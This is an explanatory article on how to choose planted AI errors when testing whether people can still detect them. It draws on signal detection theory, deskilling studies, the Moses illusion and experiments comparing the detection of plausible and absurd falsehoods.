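# Choosing which AI errors to plant when testing whether people can still catch them

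## What is an error probe, and what is it meant to measure?

People who work with AI systems have to check the output, and checking takes knowledge of the task. If people lose their own ability at a task after relying on AI for it, which is called deskilling, they may also lose the knowledge they need for checking. Researchers can test for this by showing people AI output that contains an error, called a probe, and recording whether they notice it. The result depends a good deal on which error the researchers pick.

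Suppose someone asks an AI system how high Mont Blanc is. The correct answer is a little over 4,800 metres. A researcher could plant an error in this answer by changing the height to 48 metres or to 4,500 metres. The researcher could also keep the correct height but cite a source that does not exist, "Ferrand and Keller, Journal of Alpine Geodesy, 2019".

The height of 48 metres is a blatant error, one that conflicts with common knowledge or with the visible text. Catching it shows little more than that the reader was paying attention and knows roughly what a mountain is. The figure of 4,500 metres is a plausible error, a false statement that fits what the reader expects to be true. Someone who catches it either remembers the height or doubted the figure enough to look it up, and the researchers cannot tell which unless they also record what the reader did. Readers can catch the invented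 reference by searching for the article, even if they know nothing about mountains, and a geographer who doesn't search may miss it. Readers may also miss it because the test allowed no time or no internet access for a search.

These are all planted errors, which researchers put into the text by hand or with a model. A natural error is one that an AI system made in ordinary use, without being told to. Planting is practical because the researchers know where the errors are and how many there are. Somebody has to find natural errors first, and may miss the same ones that the readers miss.

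### Detection, false alarms and d′

The simplest result of such a test is the detection rate, the share of probes that people catch. On its own it is easy to misread, because a reader who marks everything as wrong scores 100%. The test therefore needs correct material as well, and a count of false alarms, meaning correct items that the reader marks as wrong. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people decide under uncertainty, combines the two rates into a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d prime"):

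d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z(p) gives the value below which a proportion p of the standard normal curve lies, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is about 0.84 and z(20%) is about −0.84. The formula is based on a model in which every item raises some amount of suspicion in the reader. That amount varies around zero for correct items and around a higher value, d′, for errors, with the same spread in both cases. The reader marks every item whose suspicion exceeds a personal threshold. A reader who lowers the threshold catches more errors and raises more false alarms, but d′ does not change.

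If group A of readers catches 80% of the errors and marks 20% of the correct items as wrong, its score is 0.84 + 0.84, or about 1.68. If group B catches 90% but also marks 40% of the correct items, its score is 1.28 + 0.25, or about 1.53. Group B is worse at telling wrong from right, and catches more errors because it has a lower threshold for marking an item as wrong. If group A became suspicious enough to mark 40% of the correct items, then under the model it would catch about 92% of the errors. The difference between the two scores is too small for a modest test to establish. With a hundred errors and a hundred correct items per group, and independent judgements, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.29, twice the difference.

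The distinction matters for skill loss because detection can fall for at least two reasons. After a year with an AI assistant, people may know less about the task, or they may know as much as before but trust the assistant more, so that it takes more to make them object. Only the loss of knowledge is deskilling in the sense used here. It should lower d′, whereas an increase in trust alone should leave d′ unchanged and lower both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. The formula gives no usable estimate for probes that everybody catches (a ceiling effect) or nobody catches (a floor effect), because z has no finite value at 100% or 0%.

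### What skill-loss studies have measured

Researchers who study skill loss want a test of this kind because ordinary records of work seldom show how many errors there were to catch. The best-known field evidence of deskilling, which comes from colonoscopy, has this problem. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

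Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after Polish clinics began using AI routinely. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 colonoscopies) to 22.4% (145 of 648). A before-and-after comparison like this can suggest a hypothesis but is open to confounding, according to the grading of research on AI and clinical reasoning in Sánchez's *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026).

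*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) collects the objections other doctors published to this result. Probably the most serious is that the patients before and after differed in characteristics that affect how often a doctor finds something. Nobody knows how many adenomas the patients had, so a lower rate may mean that the doctors missed more or that there were fewer to find. Budzyń and colleagues also did not report withdrawal times (how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel while drawing the instrument out), so haste could account for part of the fall. Only nineteen endoscopists took part. Two related outcomes, the number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced lesions, did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

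A later Norwegian trial found no loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first before AI, then with it, then after its removal. They measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Among experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after its removal. Among inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the rise nearly disappeared once the analysis accounted for which doctor did each procedure. Six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed the same. The mix of patients can also affect the results. Every five years of age raised the odds of a finding by about 17%, and patients under surveillance for an earlier polyp or cancer had more than twice the odds of patients who came with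 symptoms.

Expressed as an odds ratio, the Polish fall is about 0.73. The Norwegian estimate for all 13 doctors is 0.95, with a 95% interval from 0.82 to 1.11, which excludes a fall that large. But the studies tested doctors in different situations. Budzyń and colleagues tested them on unassisted procedures during a period when they were using AI in others, while Pedersen and colleagues tested them after AI use had ended, and suggest that any loss may fade by then. Some of the inexperienced doctors in the Norwegian study also did very few procedures in the last phase, one of them only 14, so the study could have missed a modest loss in that group.

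Neither study used probes in the strict sense, because a probe is an error in the material a person has to check, and an adenoma is something in the patient. Finding adenomas unaided is at best a stand-in for the ability to notice that an AI system has missed one.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, came closer to testing error-catching in a randomised experiment with 52 mostly junior software engineers. The engineers used Python every week but did not know Trio, a Python library for programs that keep several operations going at once. Everyone had 35 minutes to build two small features with Trio, and half had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. Everyone then took a 25-minute quiz, without AI, on debugging, code reading and concepts. The researchers left out code writing because a programmer can easily fix syntax errors with a web search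 or a question to an AI system.

In its account of the trial, Anthropic, the AI company where both researchers work, described debugging as the ability to identify and diagnose errors in code. It said the trial tested debugging because people need this skill to detect faulty AI-generated code. The group that used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and the group that worked by hand averaged 67%. Anthropic describes this in its summary as "17% lower", but the gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the by-hand group's score. The gap was widest on the debugging questions. The researchers guess that this is because people without AI ran into more errors while coding and learned from having to fix them.

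The experiment has drawn criticism, some of it fair. *Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"*, a programmer's blog post, objects that the group without AI also lacked code completion, which the assistant in effect gave the others, so the experiment compared tools with no tools. It also quotes a member of the group without AI who ran out of time because the bug-finding questions were so hard. These points cast doubt on what exactly caused the difference in scores. But worse tools and more stress would be expected to lower the scores of the group without AI, and that group scored higher. *Opinionated Read*, another blog review, makes two points that bear more directly on error-catching. The quiz came straight after the task, so it may have measured short-term recall, and the paper prints only examples of the questions, so outsiders cannot judge how hard the bugs were.

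There are two further reasons for caution in reading this as evidence of deskilling. First, the participants had no skill with Trio to lose. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026), a paper on medical training, distinguishes deskilling, which it describes as regression through disuse, from "never-skilling", the failure to acquire a competence in the first place. The programmers' result belongs under never-skilling. Second, a programmer who is asked to find a bug knows that there is one. The same programmer may still accept the faulty code when an assistant presents it as finished, and a quiz score does not separate sensitivity from a readiness to suspect.

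### Why confidence is a poor substitute

Asking people whether they can still check AI output would take much less effort than planting errors. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, a survey of students and staff at a German university of applied sciences. The survey ran in three waves over about six months, with 21, 36 and 23 respondents. Each wave included four mathematical problems, from a simple percentage to an optimisation under constraints. Respondents who used ChatGPT on a problem said whether they thought the solution was correct and whether they could prove it, and the researchers scored the submitted answers.

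Accuracy fell from 95.2% on the easiest problem to 47.8% on the hardest. On the hardest problem, respondents' belief that they had the right answer exceeded their actual accuracy by 34.6 percentage points, and their confidence that they could prove it was 13.8 points lower than that belief. So people did sense that checking an answer was harder than accepting it, but not nearly enough. The paper describes the study as exploratory. It had no control group, the sample changed from wave to wave, and there were no significance tests. Only respondents who had used ChatGPT answered the confidence questions, so the confidence and accuracy figures may come from slightly different groups.

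The more basic limitation is that the survey contained no planted errors. Solving problems and noticing errors in someone else's solutions are related skills, but a person can fail at one without failing at the other. Self-reported confidence may even be misleading. Tsim and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which people became less accurate at detecting AI errors as they relied more on AI, while their confidence did not drop. If that holds generally, a survey of confidence would not reveal the loss of skill.

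### A detection rate depends on the person and the errors

A test with probes avoids these difficulties but introduces another, which is that the result depends on both the group and the set of errors. A group that catches 85% of the errors in one set would get a different figure with different errors, so it is misleading to report that the group "catches 85% of AI errors".

The mix of planted errors can hide a loss of ability. In a made-up example, readers catch 95% of blatant errors and 40% of plausible ones. After a year of relying on AI, they still catch 95% of the blatant errors but only 20% of the plausible ones. If researchers test them with nine blatant errors for every plausible one, the overall detection rate falls from 89.5% to 87.5%, and the study will probably report no loss. If the proportions are reversed, the overall rate falls from 45.5% to 27.5%. Computing d′ corrects for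 how readily people object, but it doesn't solve this problem, because the detection rate used to calculate it still depends on which errors the researchers chose.

Very little skill-loss research has addressed this. None of the four studies described above varied the kind of error to see whether a loss appears with one kind but not another. Shen and Tamkin compared debugging with other types of question, not one type of bug with another. Hümmer and colleagues varied the difficulty of the problems, but their study included no errors to catch.

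The two colonoscopy studies may disagree partly because they counted different things. The Polish rate includes adenomas of any size, while the Norwegian rate excludes anything under 5 mm. Pedersen and colleagues concede that this exclusion may hide some of the effect of AI. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma of 5 mm or less from 26.5% to 33.7%, and the share with one of 6 to 9 mm from 5.8% to 10.6%. Much of the gain was therefore in the smallest adenomas. If doctors lose skill mainly at the tasks AI has been doing for them, and that loss is confined to the smallest adenomas, the Polish rate would fall and the Norwegian rate would barely change.

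## What makes one AI error harder to notice than another?

To catch an error, a reader must attend to the passage that contains it, recall or work out what should be there, notice that the two conflict, and judge the conflict worth flagging. Whichever step fails, researchers see the same result: the reader missed the planted error.

People can fail to catch an AI error for several reasons, and lack of subject knowledge is only one of them. If an AI answer wrongly gives Mont Blanc's height as 4,500 metres, a reader skimming for the name of the nearest airport may not take in the figure. A second reader may read it carefully but not know how high the mountain is. A third may know the height but read on because 4,500 looks plausible. A fourth may notice the difference but assume the system was rounding.

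The measure d′ should stay the same when people only come to trust an assistant more, but trust may also make them skim. Suppose readers would catch 80% of the errors and wrongly mark 20% of the correct items. If they skip half of the material, these rates fall to 40% and 10%, and d′ falls from about 1.68 to about 1.03, although the readers know as much as before. A lower d′ therefore doesn't establish a loss of knowledge without a separate check on what people know or what they read.

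### The Moses illusion

The best-studied case of people missing an error they could have corrected is the Moses illusion, from a 1981 experiment by Erickson and Mattson. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", although it was Noah who took them.

Lack of knowledge explains very little of why people miss errors. *Moses illusions, fast and slow* (Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys, 2025) cites an experiment in which people fell for 54% of questions containing a false detail. The figure was still 52% when the researchers counted only the questions whose correct version the person could answer. *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion* (Cantor and Marsh, 2017) notes that readers often miss a reference to the Atlantic as the largest ocean, yet later show that they know it is the Pacific.

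The main explanation is that an error is harder to notice when it resembles the correct answer. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", even though they know the story is about Noah. Moses and Noah are both male leaders from the Bible, and far fewer people are fooled if the question names Nixon instead. Park and Reder proposed in 2004 that people check only roughly whether a sentence fits what they remember, and look harder only when the fit is poor. The wording probably also makes the error harder to notice, because people are asked for a number and the name is taken for granted. People may give equally little scrutiny to a wrong name in a background clause of an AI answer.

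Beucler and colleagues tested whether people who miss an error still notice anything. In their first experiment, 100 people answered 20 trivia questions, half of which contained an impostor, such as Snow White in place of Cinderella. They answered each question twice, first quickly while doing a second task, then without a time limit. Some people spotted the impostor in their quick answer, so catching it doesn't always take slow reflection. Those who missed it were less confident in their answers than people were on the unaltered questions, even when they had to hurry. They had apparently registered part of the mismatch without acting on it. A test that records only whether people object would not distinguish them from readers who suspected nothing.

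The third experiment directly varied how close the impostor was to the correct word, for example by using Pocahontas as a weaker impostor for Cinderella. Both the accuracy of the quick answers and the drop in confidence tended to depend on this closeness. Earlier studies that Beucler and colleagues review found that people fall for the illusion more often when they have to do a second task at the same time, and that people with more working memory detect it better. The same error may therefore be harder to catch at the end of a long shift.

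None of these rates estimates how often people miss errors in general. Beucler and colleagues chose questions that most people could answer, and dropped one because people had caught its error too often in an earlier experiment. That is reasonable for studying how the illusion works, but it means the choice of questions partly determined the rate. They also point out that it is hard to tell whether people who missed an error lacked the relevant knowledge or had it but didn't notice the conflict. Researchers can test people's knowledge after the trick questions, but by then people are tired, and exposure to the false versions makes them worse at answering the true ones.

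### Noticing an error without reporting it

In the late 1970s, reading researchers studied whether children monitor their own understanding. They put a contradiction or an out-of-place sentence into a passage and recorded whether the child mentioned it. This error-detection method is close to a probe test, and many children and adults did badly on it.

In *Comprehension Monitoring and the Error Detection Paradigm*, Winograd and Johnston (1980) tested whether children notice errors planted in a text, and came to doubt the method. Twenty sixth-grade pupils read four deliberately vague stories about a circus or a church, each with an eighth sentence that did not fit. The researchers then asked up to ten questions, starting with "Any comments?" Only 56% of the good readers and 18% of the weaker ones mentioned all four errors, which the researchers considered very blatant. Without one of the stories,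 the figures were 88% and 45%, so that story accounted for much of the poor result.

The result also depended on how much the researchers prompted the children. In 41% of cases, the child mentioned the odd sentence during the first reading. In another 31%, the child mentioned it during the first four questions, the last of which was "Did everything make sense?" Much later, when asked whether any sentences didn't fit, children identified the odd sentence in five of the 22 remaining cases. Counting only spontaneous remarks would have given a far lower detection rate for the same children and errors.

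Winograd and Johnston could not tell whether the children who reported no errors had missed them or had noticed them and said nothing. They had told the pupils that other sixth graders wrote the stories, which should have made criticism easier. But a child who says that a sentence makes no sense is admitting to not having understood it, and may take that as a sign of reading poorly. Failing to report an error is therefore weak evidence of failing to understand the passage. An adult who can't follow an AI system's argument may well hesitate to say so for the same reason, particularly if the system is usually right.

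A later study with sixth graders, *Effects of Passage Type on Comprehension Monitoring and Recall*, measured reading times as well as spoken reports. By these measures, all the pupils detected the inconsistencies while reading, but the good readers were better at reporting them afterwards. A reader can slow down at a sentence without knowing what is wrong with it, so the reading times don't show that the weaker readers could have corrected the inconsistencies. They do suggest that some of the gap between good and weak readers arises after they first react to an inconsistency.

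People also differ in how readily they detect conflicts of any kind. *Domain-General Conflict Monitoring Predicts Neural and Behavioral Indices of Linguistic Error Processing* (Brothers, Zeitlin and colleagues, 2021) linked this ability to how healthy young adults process errors in what they read. Two groups of readers that differ in this ability may catch different numbers of errors even if they know the subject equally well. Testing the same people before and after a period of AI use reduces this problem.

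### Features that researchers can fix in advance

The four steps suggest which features of an error should make it easier or harder to catch. Researchers can record most of these features by inspecting the error before anyone takes a test.

An error of meaning is harder to notice than an error of form, such as a garbled phrase, because it can occur in a well-written sentence, whereas anyone reading the words will notice a garbled phrase. AI systems make few errors of form, so Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, already saw little point in dividing grammatical errors into finer types. One of their examples is a text about "the positive emoticons in cats", where the right word must be "emotions".

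An error is harder to notice when it is close to the truth, as the Moses illusion illustrates. The difficulty also depends on whether the reader can expose the error from the sentence alone or needs another passage, common knowledge, or an outside source. If the evidence is in another passage, the reader has to remember one passage while reading the other. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) gives the example of a scientific paper whose introduction claims a 2.5-fold speed-up while the results report 2.25.

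Errors can also be omissions. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of an instruction to clear old accounts out of a database. The correct command deletes all users whose status is "inactive", but the faulty version lacks that condition and deletes everyone. An omission leaves no wrong words to notice, so the reader has to think of what is missing.

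How hard an error is to notice also depends on the reader's expertise, because experts know things by heart that laypeople have to look up. In code, even a visible addition can look correct. *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (Tambon, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2024) describes a function that should return the flags of a command-line program, which are the options a user can type. Codex, an early code-writing model, returned them in sorted order, which nobody had asked for and which made the output wrong. The code looks reasonable at first glance, and a reader has to compare it with the request to see the problem.

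The effect of confident or hedged wording is harder to predict. A "perhaps" could prompt a reader to check a claim, or it could make the reader less inclined to object, since the claim is weaker.

| Feature | "Emoticons" for "emotions" | Mont Blanc "perhaps 4,500 metres" | Invented article | 2.5 for 2.25 | Deletion without its condition | Unrequested sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form or meaning | form | meaning | meaning | meaning | meaning | meaning |
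| Closeness to the truth | close in spelling only | close | no true version exists | close | one condition short | one operation too many |
| What exposes it | the sentence itself | memory or a reference work | a search | the results section | the stated purpose | the request, or a test |
| One place or spread | one place | one place | one place | two passages | one place | one line and the request |
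| Commission or omission | commission | commission | commission | commission | omission | commission |
| Wording | assured | hedged | assured | assured | assured | not applicable |
| Expertise needed | ordinary English | some geography | none, with a search | little | database commands | programming |
| Step where readers probably miss it | attending | recalling | recalling | seeing the conflict | working out what should be there | seeing the conflict |

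The last row is an informed guess. Recall helps almost nobody spot the invented article, for instance, because an article they have never heard of may still exist.

The table omits severity because severity concerns what happens if nobody catches the error. The deletion command could destroy a company's records, while "emoticons" would embarrass the writer. A very small change can do great harm. For *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026) altered radiology reports. In one report, they moved a lesion from the right frontal lobe to the left, which could lead to a biopsy on the wrong side.

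Labels such as "minor" and "major" can refer to either how harmful an error is or how easy it is to notice, and readers of a study need to know which. Dou and colleagues asked annotators to rate the severity of each error on a three-point scale, from almost no impact on quality to nearly ruining the text. This scale measures how much an error disturbs the reader, so a dangerous error that reads smoothly would get a low rating.

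### What the existing classifications are for

Researchers have classified AI errors several times, mostly for purposes other than testing people, and each classification has gaps that matter for choosing which errors to plant.

Dou and colleagues designed Scarecrow, a scheme with ten types of problem, so that ordinary readers could point out what was wrong with machine-written news. Five types concern language, such as redundancy and self-contradiction. Three concern facts, namely bad arithmetic, violations of common sense, and "encyclopedic" errors, which are statements the annotator knows to be false. The other two are "reader issues", technical jargon and "Needs Google", which annotators use for claims they would have to look up, whether or not the claims are true. The same false sentence can therefore be an encyclopedic error for one reader and a "Needs Google" for another. This complicates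 counting errors but accurately records what each reader could tell.

The scheme has two limitations as a source of errors to plant. Its makers refined the error types to fit what non-experts notice, so it is a poor guide to errors that non-experts overlook. Annotators also record errors by marking stretches of text, and omissions other than missing words leave no text to mark.

Even trained annotators each marked only a small part of what others marked. On average, one annotator marked 35% of the words that nine other annotators of the same paragraph had called redundant, 9% of those they had called self-contradictory, and 3% of those they had called encyclopedic errors. These are not detection rates, because the nine could be wrong and a different label counted as a miss. Dou and colleagues had ten people read every paragraph because of this low overlap.

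*Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (Mishra, Asai and colleagues, 2024) sorts errors into six types for a different purpose, which is to train a program that finds and repairs false statements. The types largely correspond to the repair needed. An entity error needs one name, date or similar item replaced, and a relation error needs a different verb, preposition or adjective. An editor usually has to remove the other four types: whole sentences that contradict the evidence, invented things, subjective claims and unverifiable claims. The scheme leaves out errors of common sense, arithmetic and logic.

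For a reader who doesn't look anything up, an error's type is a poor guide to how hard it is to notice. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025), which reuses the six types, illustrates an entity error with "The Eiffel Tower is in Berlin", which nearly every adult would catch. Mishra and colleagues' example of the same type gives the footballer Lionel Messi's birthday as 12 June instead of 24 June, which hardly anyone but a devoted fan would catch. Invented things vary as much, from an annual conference of dragons to a book called *The Messi Diaries*. Mishra and colleagues write that entity errors are usually evident and can be corrected with one reference, whereas invented entities require a search through several sources. That may hold for someone who has the references open.

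The borders between the types are also unclear, which makes their detection rates harder to compare. *PFME* (2024), which proposes stricter definitions, criticises the scheme as subjective, particularly for invented, subjective and unverifiable claims. Mishra and colleagues' figures give this criticism some support. Their trained annotators reached 75.1% agreement on whether a sentence contained an error, but only 60.3% on the exact type.

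Tambon and colleagues sorted 333 faulty pieces of Python from three early models into ten bug patterns to help programmers test model-written code. The patterns include syntax errors, missing corner cases (unusual inputs that the code fails to handle) and references to objects that don't exist. Two people labeled the pieces independently and agreed on 258 of the 333. The patterns describe what the model did wrong, and some also indicate how the bug will be discovered. Code with a syntax error won't run, while a missing corner case may go unnoticed until the unusual input occurs. However, all 333 pieces had failed a benchmark's tests, so the collection excludes bugs that those tests would miss, which may be the ones a human reviewer most needs to catch.

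More recent collections come closer to what a probe test needs. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Flash damage correct answers in four ways: reversing cause and effect, omitting a crucial detail, swapping a name or number, or inverting a logical condition. The model also graded each error as low, medium or high according to how hard it would be for a generic reader to spot. Human annotators checked 64 of the damaged technical answers and confirmed that 92.2% were wrong. For creative writing, they confirmed only 59.4% of 32, so a model's attempt to plant an error fails fairly often where right and wrong are less clear. These checks establish that most of the errors exist, but the difficulty grades are still only a model's estimates for an unspecified reader. That was enough for Don-Yehiya and colleagues, who built the set to study how models use feedback.

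Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and recorded what contradicted each one, for example a figure in the results, a table or, in nine cases, only an image. He also verified that a reader could in principle detect every error from the paper, which makes a miss easier to interpret because missing evidence can't explain it.

### Is "subtle" just another word for "rarely caught"?

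People who call an error subtle often mean that readers tend to miss it. In that sense, the claim that people miss subtle errors is true by definition, and no experiment could support it. Researchers could also make any result fit the claim by labeling the errors afterward, calling the ones people caught "obvious" and the ones they missed "subtle".

A subtle error can be defined as one with few features that give it away. It might be well formed, close to the truth and contradicted only by a distant passage. Researchers can then test whether people miss such errors more often. The Moses experiments show that this works with human readers, since the researchers first chose closer and more distant impostors and then counted how many people missed them.

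Results in Alharbi followed the same order, though the readers were two AI models. Working from the text alone, one model caught 67% of the invalid statistical claims, such as a "significant" improvement with a p-value of 0.08, and the other caught 28%. In that example, the contradiction is within one sentence. When numbers conflicted with a distant passage or table, the rates were 36% and 1%, and neither model caught any reversed trends. This fits the expectation that errors are harder to catch when the evidence is spread out, but the error types differ in other ways too. The two models also had very different rates on the same errors, so difficulty depends on the reader as well as the error, and the order might be different for human reviewers.

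Predictions about which errors are easy to notice can be wrong. Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues included physiologically impossible findings that any radiologist should recognise immediately, and the two models they tested caught these least often. They could discover this only because they hadn't defined "obvious" by what the models caught.

Researchers choose the features because they already know what people tend to miss, which is harmless as long as they test the features on new errors and new readers. Plausibility needs more care than the other features because it depends on the reader's expectations, which researchers can't determine from the sentence alone. They can ask a separate group of similar people to rate how likely each statement sounds, with true statements mixed in, and finalise the ratings before the test begins. If readers in the test catch the likely-sounding falsehoods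 as often as the unlikely-sounding ones, the prediction that plausible errors are harder to notice was wrong.

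## How much harder are plausible falsehoods to catch than absurd ones?

Readers catch plausible falsehoods less often than absurd ones. The most direct evidence with AI-written text comes from *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), in which Nahar, Seo and colleagues showed 419 people answers that were true, slightly false or grossly false. Without a warning, participants marked about a quarter of the slightly false answers as inaccurate and about half of the grossly false ones.

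### The same question with three answers

The researchers took 54 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether AI systems repeat common misconceptions. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, answered each question, and the researchers checked the answers against other sources. They then had the model play a game that it could win by making things up. For the slightly false version, it had to change minor details or add a twist and keep the answer believable. For the grossly false version, it had to add "substantial and noticeable fabrications" while still trying to be believable. Every answer had to be two or three sentences long.

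One question is about Napoleon's height. In the true answer he is 1.69 metres tall, slightly below the average for men. In the slightly false version he is 1.63 metres tall, notably short for his time, and nicknamed the Little Corporal because of it. In the grossly false version he is 2.18 metres tall and towers over his contemporaries.

The participants were American adults from Prolific, a website for paid research. Each saw 18 answers, six of each version. Different participants saw different versions of the answer to the same question, so the topic can't explain why one version fooled more people than another. Participants could click "like", "dislike" or "share" before rating the answer's accuracy from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). For about half of them, each answer came with a warning that it might contain inaccurate information.

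| Version | Mean rating, no warning | Mean rating, warning | Marked inaccurate, no warning | Marked inaccurate, warning | d′, no warning | d′, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3.98 | 4.00 | 8.6% | 8.0% | – | – |
| Slightly false | 3.29 | 3.13 | 25.3% | 31.8% | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Grossly false | 2.56 | 2.30 | 48.4% | 57.4% | 1.32 | 1.59 |

An answer counts as marked inaccurate if the participant gave it a 1 or a 2. The false-alarm rate of 8.6% is the share of true answers left after subtracting those that participants rated accurate (72.5%) and those they were unsure about (18.9%). The d′ values are approximate because they are calculated from these pooled rates.

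The gap in d′ between slightly false and grossly false answers is about 0.6, and it hardly depends on what counts as catching an error. If "unsure" also counts as an objection, d′ is 0.59 for the slightly false answers and 1.20 for the grossly false ones. Participants missed many of the grossly false answers too. Those who received no warning rated 27% of them as accurate, compared with 50% of the slightly false ones.

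Readers in the study by Nahar and colleagues objected to slightly false answers about three times as often as to true ones, which is poor but well above guessing. The researchers describe detection as near or below chance, taking chance to be 40% because two of the five ratings count as correct. That baseline assumes readers pick ratings at random, which these readers clearly didn't do.

### Did the warning work better on absurd errors?

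The warning lowered the mean rating of slightly false answers by 0.16 and of grossly false answers by 0.26, and left the ratings of true answers almost unchanged. A researcher who tested only grossly false answers would have reported a larger benefit than one who tested only slightly false answers.

It is doubtful, though, that the warning helped more with gross falsehoods. Nahar and colleagues found that its effect varied across the three versions (p = 0.008), but a difference between its effects on true and false answers could explain that. They also found that the warning lowered the ratings of each kind of falsehood when tested separately, and they report no test comparing the two reductions. Their published test statistics imply standard errors of about 0.07 and 0.09 for the reductions, so a difference of 0.10 would be significant only if participants' average ratings of the two kinds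 had a correlation of about 0.8 or more. Measured by d′, the warning helped nearly as much with slight falsehoods (0.23) as with gross ones (0.27).

This warning was general. A specific one may change which errors people catch as well as how many. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts rarely noticed false citation details in AI answers until they had a list of error types to look for.

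### Why the size of the gap is uncertain

The grossly false answers were further from the truth than the others, but they also sounded more sensational. In one, the model changed "white" to "a brilliant shade of neon green" and called this a closely guarded secret of the world's space agencies. A reader who knew nothing about the subject could reject that answer on its tone. The researchers had also asked the model for noticeable fabrications, so part of the result merely confirms that the model followed its instructions.

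The slightly false answers may have been unusually hard to catch for a different reason. Many people believe Napoleon was very short, so the false height of 1.63 metres fits their expectations better than the true one. TruthfulQA collects questions on topics like this. On a subject without a popular misconception, a small change to a number might be easier to catch, or readers might have no expectation either way.

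Some of the slightly false answers may also have contained little that was wrong. To make sure the altered answers were false, the researchers had two models judge whether each one still implied the true answer. But an answer can fail to imply the true one just by leaving something out. Readers who accepted such an answer would have been right, but the experiment would have counted them as fooled.

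Rating an answer on request also differs from catching an error in ordinary use, where nobody asks how accurate an answer is. Pressing the "dislike" button is a little closer to a spontaneous objection. Without a warning, participants disliked 10% of the true answers, 25% of the slightly false ones and 44% of the grossly false ones, the same order as in the ratings. But after the first answer, they knew they would be asked about accuracy.

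Nahar and colleagues did not ask participants to look anything up, and participants spent about 13 minutes on the 18 answers, or about 43 seconds each. The researchers also chose not to ask whether participants knew the correct answers, because that question would have made them think harder about accuracy. We therefore can't tell how many misses came from not knowing the answer.

GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and nobody seems to have published a repeat with answers from a current model. *Who Detects Better?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 251 people with five newer models on 346 questions containing five categories of error, including errors of common sense and logic. It mainly found that the models were generally more accurate than the people, which doesn't show how much the categories differed for human readers. The order that Nahar and colleagues found probably doesn't depend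 on which model wrote the answers, since it fits the results of the Moses experiments, which used trivia questions written by people. The size of the gap, however, could well be different today.

There is some evidence that errors people miss are also harder to detect from their brain activity. *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026) used EEG, which records electrical activity through the scalp, to study people judging AI-generated text. Brain signals differed between the false words that readers judged correctly and those they misjudged. The researchers could also use the signals to predict whether a passage contained a falsehood, but less accurately when readers had missed it. In the Moses experiments, people who missed an impostor were still less confident than usual. If convincing AI errors lower confidence less, then measuring confidence alongside detection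 would reveal less of what readers half noticed.

### The same wrong answer with a different explanation

Other researchers have kept the wrong answer the same and changed the text around it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people use an AI system's explanation to estimate the probability that its answer was correct. Some answered specialist exam questions, which most participants could not have answered unaided, and others answered trivia questions. With the systems' ordinary explanations, participants overestimated how often the answers were right.

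In a second experiment, the researchers combined three lengths with three degrees of expressed confidence to produce nine kinds of explanation. Longer explanations made participants more confident in the answers, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. Their confidence also varied with the wording. When the researchers matched the confidence of the wording to the probability that the model assigned to its answer, participants became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

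If length makes people more willing to accept right and wrong answers alike, it leaves d′ unchanged. Hedges that follow the model's real uncertainty raise d′ because they help people tell which answers are wrong. Researchers can accidentally create a similar clue in a probe test by using "perhaps" more often in the planted errors than in the correct items. A reader can then score well by objecting to every "perhaps".

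In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured whether people agreed with wrong answers, as well as how confident they were. They gave 308 people eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether all mammals except the platypus give birth to live young. Each question came with an answer from a fictitious AI system called Theta, and half of these answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, three clickable sources, or both, and others had neither. Participants then gave their own answer, so anyone who agreed with a wrong answer had missed the error.

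| What came with the answer | Agreed with a wrong answer | Agreed with a correct answer | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.2% | 67.2% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 82.8% | 78.2% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 68.2% | 73.4% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 76.9% | 79.9% | 0.10 |

For these d′ values, disagreeing with a wrong answer counts as a catch and disagreeing with a correct one counts as a false alarm. Two of the values are negative, so participants agreed more often with the wrong answers than with the correct ones. This happened because Kim and colleagues kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so the wrong answer was usually the one people expected.

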